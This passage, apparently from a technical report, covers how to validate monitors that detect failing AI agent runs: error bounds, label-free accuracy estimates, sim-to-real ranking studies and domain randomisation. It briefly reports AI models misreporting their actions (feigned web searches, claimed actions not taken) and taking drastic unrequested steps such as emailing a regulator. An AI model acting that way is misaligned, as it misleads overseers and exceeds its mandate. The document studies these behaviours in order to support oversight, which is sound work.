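where v measures the complexity of the monitor class (its VC dimension) and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. For a linear monitor with nine features (v = 10), 10,000 runs per setting and δ = 5%, this term alone is 0.57.

The bound is more useful for explaining why a large distance can leave a monitor's performance unchanged. Suppose live runs contain order numbers in a new format. A classifier could separate test runs from live runs perfectly, giving a distance of 2, while a deterministic check that compares refund amounts would work exactly as before. The bound covers the worst monitor in the class, and the operator's monitor may ignore the feature that changed.

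The opposite case, where the measured gap is small but the monitor fails, is more dangerous. Suppose 1% of runs fail in both settings, but the failures are loops on the benchmark and early stops that resemble healthy runs in deployment. Because only 1% of runs differ, no classifier could tell benchmark runs from deployment runs with more than 50.5% accuracy on a balanced sample. Yet a monitor that detected 80% of the loops might detect none of the early stops. Its total error would rise by only 0.8 percentage points because failures are rare. The bound allows this rise because it limits only total error.

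A monitor's error can rise even when the distance is zero. In the earlier example where project maintainers replaced automated tests as the standard for code, the 1,000 runs stayed the same, but the labels of 300 changed from healthy to failing. Any monitor must be wrong about each of those 300 under one of the two standards, so λ is at least 0.3. The monitor's error was 11% against the tests and 38% against the maintainers' judgments, just under the bound of 41%. An operator can't detect this gap from unlabelled runs, because λ depends on the live labels.

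### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods go further and try to estimate a monitor's live accuracy from its scores. Each replaces the missing labels with an assumption.

If the monitor gives probabilities, the operator can add them up to estimate how many runs failed. Suppose the monitor gives 100 live runs a failure probability of 80% and another 900 a probability of 2%, and raises an alarm on the first group. The expected number of failures is 80 + 18 = 98, so the estimated detection rate is 80/98, or 82%, and the estimated precision is 80%. These estimates are reliable only if the probabilities are still correct. If 20 of the flagged runs and 78 of the others actually failed, there would still be 98 failures and 100 alarms, and the operator would see the same scores, but detection and precision would both be about 20%. Something similar happened in *Don't Blindly Trust It*,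 where the predicted failure rate stayed fairly close to the actual one although the predictor had become no better than chance.

A second method reweights labelled benchmark runs to resemble live ones. A classifier trained on equal numbers of benchmark and live runs estimates the probability c that a run is live, and each benchmark run is weighted by c/(1 − c). The monitor's weighted error on the benchmark then estimates its live error, provided that similar runs fail equally often in both settings and that the benchmark includes every kind of live run. Reweighting works worst when the two sets differ most, which is when an operator most needs it. If the classifier can separate them almost perfectly, a few benchmark runs get nearly all the weight. For example, if 10 of 1,000 runs have a weight of 90 each and the rest have 0.1 each, the estimate is about as precise as one from 12 equally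 weighted runs.

A third method compares two monitors on the same live runs. If they disagree on 20% of the runs, their error rates must add up to at least 20%, because one of them is wrong each time. Agreement is only weak evidence that they are accurate, since both can miss the same failures.

The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate when failures are rare. With base rate b, detection rate t and false-alarm rate f, the share of all runs that trigger an alarm is

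a = b·t + (1 − b)·f.

If b is 1% and a is 6%, f must be between 5.1% and 6.1%, whatever the detection rate. An operator who knows that few runs fail can therefore notice a misplaced threshold from the number of alarms alone. The operator can learn almost nothing from that number about how many failures the monitor misses. When failures are common, the number of alarms also leaves a much wider range for f. With b at 30% and a at 40%, f could be anywhere from 14% to 57%.

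### Does the test pick the same winner?

An operator often uses a benchmark to choose between monitors, and for that purpose the scores may be wrong as long as the order is right. Suppose three monitors have these AUROCs:

| Monitor | Test | Live |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Text monitor | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Telemetry monitor | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely the live scores follow a straight-line function of the test scores. With test scores x_i, live scores y_i and averages x̄ and ȳ,

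r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √(Σ(x_i − x̄)² · Σ(y_i − ȳ)²).

The averages are 0.75 and 0.70. Only the telemetry monitor differs from the average in both settings, so it alone contributes to the numerator, which is (−0.10) × (−0.10) = 0.01. The denominator is √(0.02 × 0.02) = 0.02, so r = 0.5. Spearman correlation, ρ, applies the same formula to the ranks. The order is text, probe, telemetry in the test and probe, text, telemetry in live use, so ρ is also 0.5.

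Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, point out weaknesses in both. Pearson correlation penalises a simulator that gets the order right but stretches the scores unevenly, and it can swing widely on small amounts of noise when the systems are about equally good in reality. Spearman correlation treats every swap alike, even a swap of two systems that hardly differ. They therefore introduced mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

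MMRV = (1/N) · Σ_i max_j |y_i − y_j| · [i and j are in the wrong order],

where the bracket is 1 if test and live results order the pair differently and 0 if they agree. For each system, the formula takes the largest live difference among the pairs that the test got wrong, and then averages over the N systems. In the example, only the probe and the text monitor are in the wrong order, and they differ by 0.10 in live use. The MMRV is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0) / 3 = 0.067.

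If the probe's live AUROC had been 0.71 instead of 0.80, the order would still be wrong and ρ would still be 0.5, but the MMRV would be only 0.007. The operator would then lose almost no AUROC by choosing the text monitor.

Naagarajan and Streif provide a small but real example for agent monitors by changing the simulated customer, if the second customer is treated as the deployment. The activation monitor scored slightly below the text monitor with the first customer, but with the second it reached 0.810 while the text monitor fell to 0.547. The MMRV is 0.263, a very large reversal, though it depends on a handful of successful runs.

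None of the three measures detects a drop that affects every monitor equally. If each live AUROC were 0.20 below its test value, r and ρ would be 1 and the MMRV would be 0, but the best monitor's AUROC would have fallen from 0.85 to 0.65.

### What paired tests of robots have found

Li and colleagues developed MMRV for SIMPLER, a set of simulated versions of two common robot setups. They tuned the simulated arm until recorded commands produced the recorded movements, and put photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects, but did not try to copy the real scenes exactly. In roughly 1,500 trials, policies' results in simulation correlated strongly with their results on the real robots.

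*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares SIMPLER with two other simulators, VLA-Arena and REALM. Five policies attempted versions of the same nine tabletop tasks in 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 runs on a real arm. The researchers changed the lighting and image quality, the layout, the wording of the instruction, or the objects. The first four columns of numbers are Spearman correlations with the ranking from the real runs.

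| Simulator | Vision | Layout | Language | New objects | Mean ρ | Mean r | Mean MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Not tested | 0.40 | 0.402 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.785 | 0.030 |

SIMPLER did worst here despite its earlier results, which came from different robots and policies. A simulator's validation, like a monitor's, may therefore not carry over to a new setting. VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matched the real-world ranking perfectly when the wording changed, but was unrelated to it when the lighting and image quality changed.

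The researchers also compared how the policies failed. For each policy, they gave the least damaging change a score of 0 and the most damaging a score of 1:

damage = (S_best − S_change) / (S_best − S_worst),

where S is the success rate under each kind of change. These are the averages over the five policies:

| Change | Real robot | REALM | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
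| Layout | 0.68 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Language | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| New objects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | Not tested |

New objects lowered performance the most in reality and in REALM, but comparatively little in VLA-Arena. The simulators that better matched the real pattern of performance drops also ranked the policies better, and the researchers conclude that a good simulator should make policies fail as they do in reality. This is plausible, because a simulator that makes layout changes too hard favours policies that handle layout well, whatever their other weaknesses. But with only three simulators, the two rankings of the simulators would match by chance one time in six.

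Small mismatches between tasks seemed to matter less. When the researchers replaced a banana with five other objects in REALM, success rates changed but the policies kept the same ranking.

Lightly fine-tuning the policies on data from the REALM simulator improved the agreement between simulated and real results, raising the mean Spearman correlation from 0.70 to 0.875 and lowering the mean MMRV from 0.030 to 0.015. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the pattern of performance loss matched reality less well than with no demonstrations, perhaps because the policies had memorised the simulator's tasks. An operator would need some real runs to know how many demonstrations to use.

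A comparison of only five policies is weak evidence that a simulator ranks policies correctly. Of the 120 possible orderings, 14 have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.7 with the real ranking, so a simulator that ordered the policies at random would do that well about 12% of the time. Averaging over four kinds of change only partly helps, because the same five policies appear in each. The real ranking is also uncertain. Each policy's success rate comes from about 45 real runs, five per task, and has a standard error of up to 7.5 percentage points, which is enough to swap policies of similar ability. The researchers warn against reading their results as a definitive ranking of simulators.

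Other paired studies disagree widely:

- *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) reports Spearman correlations between 0.18 and 0.58 for nine models, with the poorest match on tasks that require precise alignment.
- *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports 0.98 for picking up objects, and less certain positive correlations for opening and closing things.
- Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, rebuilt real scenes from video and found a mean Pearson correlation of 0.911 and an MMRV of 0.018 across seven tasks. An earlier system's correlation was more than 0.59 lower.
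- Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, replaced the simulator with a model that generates video of what the robot would see. The Spearman correlation was 0.970 for eight policies, and the Pearson correlation improved as they ran more trials.

Differences between the tasks explain part of the spread. The choice of policies may explain more, because policies are easy to rank when a test includes both very good and very bad ones. An operator choosing between three similar monitors has a harder ranking problem than those used to calculate most of these correlations.

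### Forecasts checked against real deployments

The closest equivalent for language models compares predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates after release. To predict the rates, the OpenAI researchers took real conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Over 60 combinations of misbehaviour and release, predicted and actual rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

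That figure is less impressive than it looks, because even a poor forecast can get a high correlation when some misbehaviours are far more common than others in every release. A pooled AUROC can look too impressive for much the same reason. For GPT-5.4, forecasting no change from the previous model did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was more useful where rates had changed. Across the releases, when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On the types of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covered, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts.

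The researchers also measured how much error came from the simulated environment and how much came from using an older model's conversations. To isolate the effect of the environment, they ran GPT-5.4 in simulation on its own production conversations and compared the result with its behavior in production. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference had to come from the environment. To isolate the effect of the conversations, they compared simulated replies to GPT-5.4's conversations with simulated replies to the older model's conversations. The environment caused most of the largest errors. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. With a perfect environment, no forecast would have been wrong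 by more than a factor of about 2.5.

### Pairing sandbox and live runs for agent monitors

An operator could separate the causes of a monitor's test-to-deployment gap in the same way by scoring it on three sets of runs: benchmark tasks, live tasks replayed in a sandbox, and live runs. If its AUROC were 0.85, 0.80 and 0.70 respectively, the new tasks would account for 0.05 of the loss and the live environment for 0.10. Scoring several monitors on the same runs would also show whether the one that did best on the benchmark also does best on live runs.

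No published study appears to have measured the gap between test and deployment for several agent monitors. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) lists an open research question, mainly for physical systems, about the conditions under which a runtime monitor is valid. Dubey compared 11 monitors in a simulator and tested monitors on real runs, but the two tests used different tasks, and no agent ran in the simulator. On the real runs, Dubey found that several monitors that appeared to differ were statistically tied, given the number of runs. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* has the right design, with people and simulated users on the same tasks, but it measures the agent and the simulators' own ratings rather than monitors.

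The closest match, *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested a single set of checks by running the same smart-home commands in a simulator and in a real home, where a camera recorded whether the lights responded. The paper defines false clearance risk as the probability that a run fails in reality given that it passed in simulation. The simulator passed all 240 light trials. In the real home, the camera showed that in 42 of them the light had not yet responded when the check ran, a risk of 17.5%. The device's reported state was wrong in 20 trials. Once the lights had time to settle, every trial passed. The simulator's reliability therefore depended on what the check measured and when.

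Zhan and colleagues also tried a second simulator. Its results matched the first's in every case that both could judge, but both passed trials that the camera showed had failed. Agreement between simulators is therefore a poor substitute for live runs. *OccuBench* (2026), which compares how different simulators rank eight agents, describes cases where an agent failed because the simulator invented a room, left a person off a list or enforced a rule that didn't exist.

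Live results from one site may not apply to another either. At two other sites, the devices updated their reported state only after confirming the change, and Zhan and colleagues found no errors in reported state.

The pairs in a paired study must be comparable. When an agent chose its own actions in the smart-home simulations, between 52% and 88% of its runs still matched the planned scenario. That share reached 100% only after the researchers changed the model and the software serving it. Discarding the unmatched runs could remove the unusual ones that a monitor most needs to handle. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues for matching the conditions instead of the steps, and suggests repeating live runs as one form of control. For a monitor, that means starting both runs from the same request, data and permissions, repeating each task, and comparing the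 two groups of scores.

Faults in the sandbox can also look like a gap between test and deployment. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) found that its sandbox returned an empty list when it couldn't interpret a query. The sandbox also ignored misspelled field names, so an agent could receive a whole database when it had tried to filter it. The study discarded 51 runs. One of the faults had hidden the behaviour the study was meant to measure, and the study found it only by looking for ways the sandbox might protect the agent. A monitor tested on such runs would appear to behave differently in deployment because of the sandbox's faults.

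Once the operator has matched runs, they should compare thresholds separately from rankings. Correlating AUROCs would not have revealed the low detection rate of Dubey's monitor on AFTraj-2K, because AUROC measures ranking and does not depend on a threshold. To test the threshold directly, the operator can fix it on sandbox runs and measure the detection and false-alarm rates on live runs.

The mix of failures should be compared separately, following the robotics finding that a simulator should make systems fail in realistic ways. A simple way to measure the difference is to add up the absolute differences between each category's share of failures in testing and in deployment, then halve the total. For the sources of failure in *Lost in Simulation*, the result is 31%, so nearly a third of the failures with simulated customers would have to change category to match the mix with people. An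 operator who knows a monitor's detection rate for each type of failure can forecast its live detection rate by weighting those rates by the live mix. Replaying tasks with Zhou and colleagues' injected tool faults could help estimate the detection rates for rarer types.

Making a simulation more realistic can change how often each kind of failure appears. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' more realistic audits, GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, and Claude Opus 4.8 more often claimed to have taken actions that it had not. A monitor built on the original audits would therefore have been based on too many drastic steps and too few false reports.

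Such a study needs many live runs. With 50 failing and 50 healthy runs, an AUROC of 0.75 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.10, as large as the live difference between the top two monitors in the worked example. If 1% of runs fail, finding 50 failures by random sampling would require labelling about 5,000 live runs. The number of monitors also matters. With five monitors, a Spearman correlation must be at least 0.9 to arise by chance less than 5% of the time, while with ten, about 0.56 is enough. Adding monitors takes little extra work, because each can score the same recorded runs.

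## Does varying the training environment make a monitor transfer?

An operator who has measured a gap between sandbox runs and live runs may be able to narrow it by training the monitor in many deliberately varied environments. Roboticists call this domain randomisation. They vary the simulator so widely that the real world should fall within the range of conditions the system was trained on.

### Where the idea comes from

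*Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces domain randomisation to 1997, when Jakobi proposed completely randomising the aspects of a simulator that have no basis in reality and slightly randomising the rest. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) applied it to a neural network that locates an object in a camera image. Their experiment is a closer parallel to a monitor than most later work because they trained a detector, while most later work trains robot policies.

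The network learned from crude simulated pictures. In each one, the researchers changed the textures, lighting, camera position and placement of objects, and added as many as ten irrelevant objects. The network was accurate to about 1.5 cm on real photographs, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. It did much worse when the simulated pictures used fewer than 1,000 different textures. The table shows the average error on real photographs when the researchers left out one kind of variation.

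| Training pictures | Object alone | Among other objects | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| All variations | 1.3 cm | 1.8 cm | 2.4 cm |
| Fixed camera | 2.0 cm | 2.4 cm | 2.9 cm |
| No irrelevant objects | 1.5 cm | 7.2 cm | 7.4 cm |

Leaving irrelevant objects out of the training scenes hardly changed the network's error when the object was alone, but it quadrupled the error in clutter, even though the network had trained on thousands of textures.

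For a robot policy μ, domain randomisation maximises the average reward over a family of environments. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the objective as

J(μ) = E_ξ [ E_τ [ Σ γ^(i−1) · r(s_i, a_i) ] ],

where ξ is a set of simulator settings drawn at random, τ is a run under those settings, r is the reward for action a_i in state s_i, and γ makes later rewards count less. For a monitor f, the equivalent is to minimise an average loss,

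L(f) = E_ξ [ E_(x,y) [ ℓ(f(x), y) ] ],

where x is a run recorded under settings ξ, y states whether it failed, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong score. A signal that predicts failure under only some settings reduces this average less than one that works under all of them, so the monitor learns to rely on it less.

### What variation costs

Suppose half of failing runs on a benchmark contain a tool error, compared with 2% of healthy runs. The developer then adds random server outages, which are equally likely in failing and healthy runs.

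| Runs hit by an outage | Failing runs with an error | Healthy runs with an error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (benchmark) | 50% | 2% | 25 |
| 3% (deployment) | 51.5% | 4.9% | 10 |
| 40% (varied training) | 70% | 41.2% | 1.7 |

A monitor trained with outages in 40% of runs learns to give errors little weight. That would help in a deployment with equally unreliable servers, where flagging every error would raise false alarms on 41% of healthy runs. But if outages affect only 3% of live runs, errors are still ten times as common in failing runs as in healthy ones, and the monitor gives them too little weight.

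Varying the training environment too widely can similarly hurt robot policies by making them cautious. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a humanoid's error in forward speed was 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges of variation, 0.20 m/s with medium ones and 0.27 m/s with wide ones. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) also found that broadening the ranges could undo earlier gains, and that the best breadth depended on the task and the algorithm.

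Choosing the ranges involves a good deal of guesswork. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) points out that the real system may lie outside them. According to *Physical AI* (2026), even a range that includes the true value helps little if training rarely samples near that value. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the real system first, then varying the settings to cover the remaining uncertainty. In the example, an operator could get the outage rate from server logs and train with rates between 0% and 10%.

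In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, OpenAI automated the choice of how widely to vary each setting of the training environment (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019). Training starts in a single environment. An algorithm then repeatedly fixes one setting at the edge of its range and measures the model's average performance there. It widens the range by a fixed step if the average is above an upper threshold, and narrows the range if the average is below a lower threshold. A developer could use the same procedure to increase the rate of tool outages for as long as a monitor's AUROC stayed acceptable.

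The researchers tested the method on a robot hand that had to turn a block to one target position after another. Each score is the average number of consecutive successes, with a maximum of 50.

| Ranges | In simulation | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

Each real score comes from only ten trials, but the difference between the first two rows is large, and those two policies ranked in the opposite order in simulation. The ranking also reversed for the two versions of the vision model that tracked the Rubik's cube. Without randomisation, the model's orientation error was 4° in simulation and 129° on real images. With randomisation, the errors were 7° and 8°.

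Automatic ranges helped the vision model for the block much less than they helped the policy. The model's error on real images was 5.1° with automatic ranges and 5.2° with ranges set by hand. The algorithm also varies only the settings its designers listed, and it widens their ranges based on results in the simulator, which don't measure how much the simulator differs from the real world.

### Varying the agent's training

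Researchers can apply domain randomisation to the agent's training, which changes the failures that occur, or to the monitor's training, which affects what signals the monitor learns to ignore. A study that varies the agent's training can report better transfer without having tested a monitor.

Alongside their benchmark of tool faults, Zhou and colleagues developed ToolRL-DR, which uses reinforcement learning to train an agent on randomly altered tool-use tasks. They took an existing training recipe for a 3-billion-parameter model and replaced its roughly 4,000 clean examples with altered ones. The alterations included typing errors, duplicate tools and misleading tool descriptions, but no runtime errors such as timeouts. The last two columns of the table below cover runtime errors, and the accuracies under errors are calculated from the published gaps.

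| Version of the model | Accuracy on clean tasks | Accuracy after a runtime error | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tool training | 60.8% | 37.1% | 23.7 |
| Trained on clean examples | 63.8% | 32.3% | 31.5 |
| Trained on altered examples | 64.3% | 41.2% | 23.1 |

Altered training left a gap about 27% smaller than clean training did on a type of fault it had never included, with no loss of accuracy on clean tasks. But the model's gap was 23.7 points before any tool training. Clean training widened it, and altered training mostly avoided that increase. The model trained on altered examples was still about four points more accurate after an error than the original model.

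Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain to greater persistence. After a runtime error, the model trained on altered examples was less likely to give up and more likely to try another call. Total failures fell from 808 to 702. Failures in which the model stopped calling tools fell from 380 to about 240, while failures with a wrong call rose from 428 to about 462.

That shift would change a monitor's detection rate even if the monitor stayed the same. Suppose a telemetry monitor catches 80% of failures that involve wrong calls and 20% of those in which the agent stops. Its overall detection rate would rise from 52% to 59% because more of the agent's failures would involve wrong calls. A different training recipe could shift the mix of failures the other way, so an operator should measure the detection rate again after retraining the agent.

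### Varying the monitor's training

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) kept the robot's policy fixed and varied the data for its failure detector. They started with SAFE's probe, which scores the policy's hidden states, and added data from runs with irrelevant objects in the scene, runs with reworded instructions and, on a real arm, runs with both.

They reran the policy under each altered condition instead of editing old recordings, because the alteration could change the robot's movements and the outcome. Developers of monitors for text agents can also either rerun the agent or edit old logs. Inserting a timeout into an old log is easy, but it doesn't show how the agent would have responded.

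The test conditions differed from ordinary scenes in more ways than the training conditions did. On the real arm, the test conditions included new objects and tasks, different lighting and different starting positions. The F1 scores in the table are averaged over nine alarm thresholds. π0, π0-FAST and OpenVLA are robot policies.

| Detector | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real | π0-FAST, real |
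|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every run | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Ordinary training and calibration | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Varied calibration only | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Varied training only | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Both varied | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

Varied training helped more than varied calibration in all four tests, and the largest gain was on the real arm. However, flagging every run would have had a higher F1 score than any of the detectors in the real π0 test. That strategy scores well on F1 when most runs fail, as about 58% did in this test, but a detector that scores below it is hard to recommend. On π0-FAST, varied training raised the detector's F1 score from slightly below that of flagging every run to slightly above it.

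Some of the gain may have come from extra data. For π0, the altered runs raised the number of failures available for training from 16 to 31 in simulation and from 27 to 53 on the real arm. A fairer comparison would have added the same number of runs from ordinary scenes.

When Rajaprakash and colleagues added changes in lighting, table textures and grammar to the training runs, the detectors generally did worse than with only irrelevant objects and paraphrases. The amount of training stayed constant, so adding more kinds of variation may have left too little training on each. The one exception was on a measure of how well the scores separated π0's successes from its failures. This measure is the area under only the part of the curve their thresholds covered, so it is not comparable with an ordinary AUROC. The original detector also scored better on it for simulated π0 at the thresholds that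 raised the fewest alarms, though the one trained with variation had the higher F1 there.

In a further test, a probe trained entirely in simulation and calibrated on altered real runs had an average F1 of 0.52 on real runs, compared with 0.48 for a probe trained and calibrated on the smaller real dataset. Simulated data could therefore substitute for scarce real data in training, but the method still needed real runs to set the threshold. Both probes scored well below the F1 achieved by flagging everything.

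### Generating more failures

In *FailureGen*, Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026) varied the failures themselves. They took the robot's movements from a recorded failure and used a video-generating model to show what those movements might do in the scene of a successful run. For example, the movements that dropped one reel of components outside a bin could be used to generate a clip of a different reel falling onto a table.

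The researchers started with 66 real training runs of a two-armed robot that picked up a reel, passed it from one arm to the other and stacked it. They combined 27 recorded failures with successful scenes to make 108 candidate clips, and used 75 of them. They labelled each clip by what it showed, because six of the 75 contained a different failure from the intended one. The test used real recordings from a separate session.

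| Training data for the detector | Failures caught | Clean runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Real, equal numbers of failing and healthy moments | 21 of 36 | 4 of 41 |
| Real, five healthy moments per failing one | 28 of 36 | 5 of 41 |
| Real and generated | 33 of 36 | 0 of 41 |

Training on generated failures increased detections and reduced false alarms, which changing the alarm threshold could not have done together. But the test was too small to be conclusive. Zero false alarms in 41 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 8.6%, and chance could explain the five extra detections. Changing the mix of real data and training for longer had already added seven detections. The researchers also corrected or excluded some test recordings after looking at false alarms, although they then scored every detector on the same final set.

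A second experiment used three tasks, chosen after an initial screening, to train and test two sizes of vision-language model. Training on generated failures raised accuracy in five of the six combinations of task and model size. The largest gain, from 84% to 97%, was for the smaller model on the task of putting a can in a drawer. On placing vials and test tubes in a rack, the smaller model stayed at 58.5% and missed nearly half the failures, while the larger one improved from 49.6% to 54.1%. Models may not be able to learn a detail as small as a slightly misplaced vial from generated video. The published percentages suggest that about eight in nine test runs were failures, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms.

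### What to vary for a text agent

Someone developing a monitor for a text agent could vary many parts of the environment. The table lists a relevant experiment for each part, but several of these experiments tested agents or refitted a monitor instead of training one on varied data.

| What to vary | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names and descriptions | Zhou and colleagues trained an agent on altered ones | The agent coped better with misleading descriptions |
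| Tool results | *Don't Blindly Trust It* trained a failure predictor under three search conditions | AUROC fell to 0.516 under a fourth |
| Error messages | Zhou and colleagues tested agents on six types | Accuracy fell by about 30 points |
| Web pages | Kara and colleagues added faults and pop-ups | Agents succeeded less often |
| Model playing the user | Naagarajan and Streif refitted monitors for a second model | The text monitor fell close to chance |
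| Run length | Kramár and colleagues added long prompts to a misuse probe's training | Missed long attacks fell from 88% to 1% |
| Agent model | Cao trained on several agents and tested on one left out | Predictions were badly wrong for some agents |
| Sampling temperature | Dubey refitted a monitor at a high temperature | It flagged 36% of healthy runs |

Three of these experiments varied a monitor's training data and then tested the monitor on something new or extreme. Only varying input length clearly worked. Length is a single quantity, so a developer can train on inputs as long as the longest the deployment will produce. Search results were harder to cover in training because none of the three conditions prepared the predictor for agents that recover from a poor start.

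Tool names, page layouts and the wording of error messages are probably good things to vary, since changing them usually shouldn't affect whether the agent's work is correct. It is less clear whether to vary the agent model. If long runs indicate failure in one agent and success in another, training on both may teach the monitor to ignore run length, even though length would have been useful for the one agent the operator uses.

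### Variation or a little real data?

Real runs show what the deployment is like, so an operator doesn't have to guess. The usual way to combine them with simulated runs is to train on a weighted sum of two losses,

L = w · L_real + (1 − w) · L_sim,

where w sets how much the real data count. Simply pooling 200 live runs with 10,000 benchmark runs gives w a value of about 0.02, so the live runs would have little influence unless the developer raised their weight.

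*A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the weight w alone may not be enough. If the model represents real and simulated inputs very differently, it learns nothing from the simulation that it can use in reality. If it can't tell them apart, it mixes up the correct responses for the two settings. It does best when the representations are close but still distinguishable. In a small artificial example, how well the representations met these two conditions accounted for about half of the variation in error, while the choice of w accounted for about a fifth.

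The same conflict could arise for a monitor if a series of short questions signaled trouble on the benchmark but was normal for live customers. A monitor that couldn't tell the two settings apart would learn a compromise that didn't suit either one.

Studies of robot policies mostly find that mixing simulated and real training data helps. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) reports that adding simulated data improved real performance by an average of 38%. *Getting Out and Getting Back* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect depends heavily on the simulator. In that study, a robot learned to sort objects from a moving belt using 100 real demonstrations, with or without about 1,500 simulated ones.

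| Training data | Success in 50 real trials |
|---|---|
| Real only | 52% |
| Real and roughly calibrated simulation | 58% |
| Real and carefully calibrated simulation | 86% |

The roughly calibrated simulation also used movements unlike those of a human operator. When the researchers tested the two features separately, an accurate simulator added about 18 points on average and human-like movement about 10, though many of the uncertainty ranges overlap. About half of the trials involved conditions that appeared in the simulated data but not in the real demonstrations, which favoured simulation. With a robot model already trained on other data, 100 real demonstrations plus the good simulation worked at least as well as 1,000 real demonstrations.

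Other results are less favourable. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid trained on 100 real and 800 simulated demonstrations completed one task in 11 of 20 trials, fewer than with 800 simulated demonstrations alone. *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025) found that a 5:1 ratio of simulated to real data still improved one method, while another never completed two of the four tasks at any ratio. *TUCO* (2026) found that carefully selected simulated demonstrations worked better than the same number chosen at random.

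The evidence for monitors is thinner. Mixing training data helped Guardian but seemed to hurt I-FailSense, and 32 labelled examples from the target setting improved McKenzie and colleagues' probes even after training on varied synthetic text. A text agent's operator can usually collect many healthy live runs but few failures, so a sensible approach is to generate failures in varied simulations and use live runs to model healthy behaviour and set the alarm threshold. The simulation-trained robot probe roughly followed this approach, though its calibration data also included failures.

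### Failures missing from the simulator

Domain randomisation averages a monitor's loss over the environments a developer has thought to include. If none of them produces a particular type of failure, that type doesn't affect the average, so the monitor can reach a low loss without learning anything specific about it. FailureGen has this limit because every clip it generates starts from a recorded failure. Its test also excluded a recording in which the robot dropped the reel during transport, because that failure was not among the three types the researchers had defined.

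Some skills carry over to new faults. Zhou and colleagues trained one agent on other faults, but not on misleading tool descriptions, and then tested it on misleading descriptions. Its accuracy was 23.0%, compared with 18.8% after training without faults and 30.3% after training on a set of the same size that included misleading descriptions. Training on other faults therefore produced a little over a third of the gain from training on misleading descriptions directly. The faults were all in the agent's inputs, and the researchers had listed them in advance.

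Suppose a monitor catches 90% of failures of the types in its training data and 10% of all others. If 30% of live failures are of other types, it will catch 66% of live failures. Adding variation to the training environment until the monitor caught every failure of the known types would raise this to only 73%, while learning to catch half of the others would raise it to 78%. Mohammadi's fault injector had a gap of this kind because it did not produce plausible final replies. These would have been easy to simulate, but only after a live run had revealed them.

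## How should a monitor be validated for deployment?

Some failures show up only in live runs, so validating a monitor mostly means collecting live runs in an orderly way. An operator decides what an alarm will do, runs the monitor on live traffic without letting it act, labels a sample of the runs, sets the threshold, tests the intervention on some of the alarms, and then watches for changes. The order matters because labels are expensive, and an operator who collects them before defining failure may have to start again.

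### Deciding what an alarm will do

An operator can use an alarm to send a finished run to a reviewer, hold back a single action, stop a run to save tokens, or interrupt the agent with a correction. These uses require very different levels of accuracy. If a review costs $4 and catching a failure saves $100, reviewing alarms saves money as long as more than 4% of them are real. In replays by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, stopping runs early required a within-task AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93. An operator who only needs to choose a model or decide whether to attempt a task can use task difficulty instead, and may not need to monitor runs.

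The planned use also determines what counts as a failure and as a detection. Someone has to decide whether the database, the customer or a maintainer ultimately determines success. An alarm should count as a detection only if it comes while the planned action is still useful. In the airline example, an alarm after the agent's reply could start a review, but it couldn't keep the passenger from reading about a refund that was never made.

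### Shadow running

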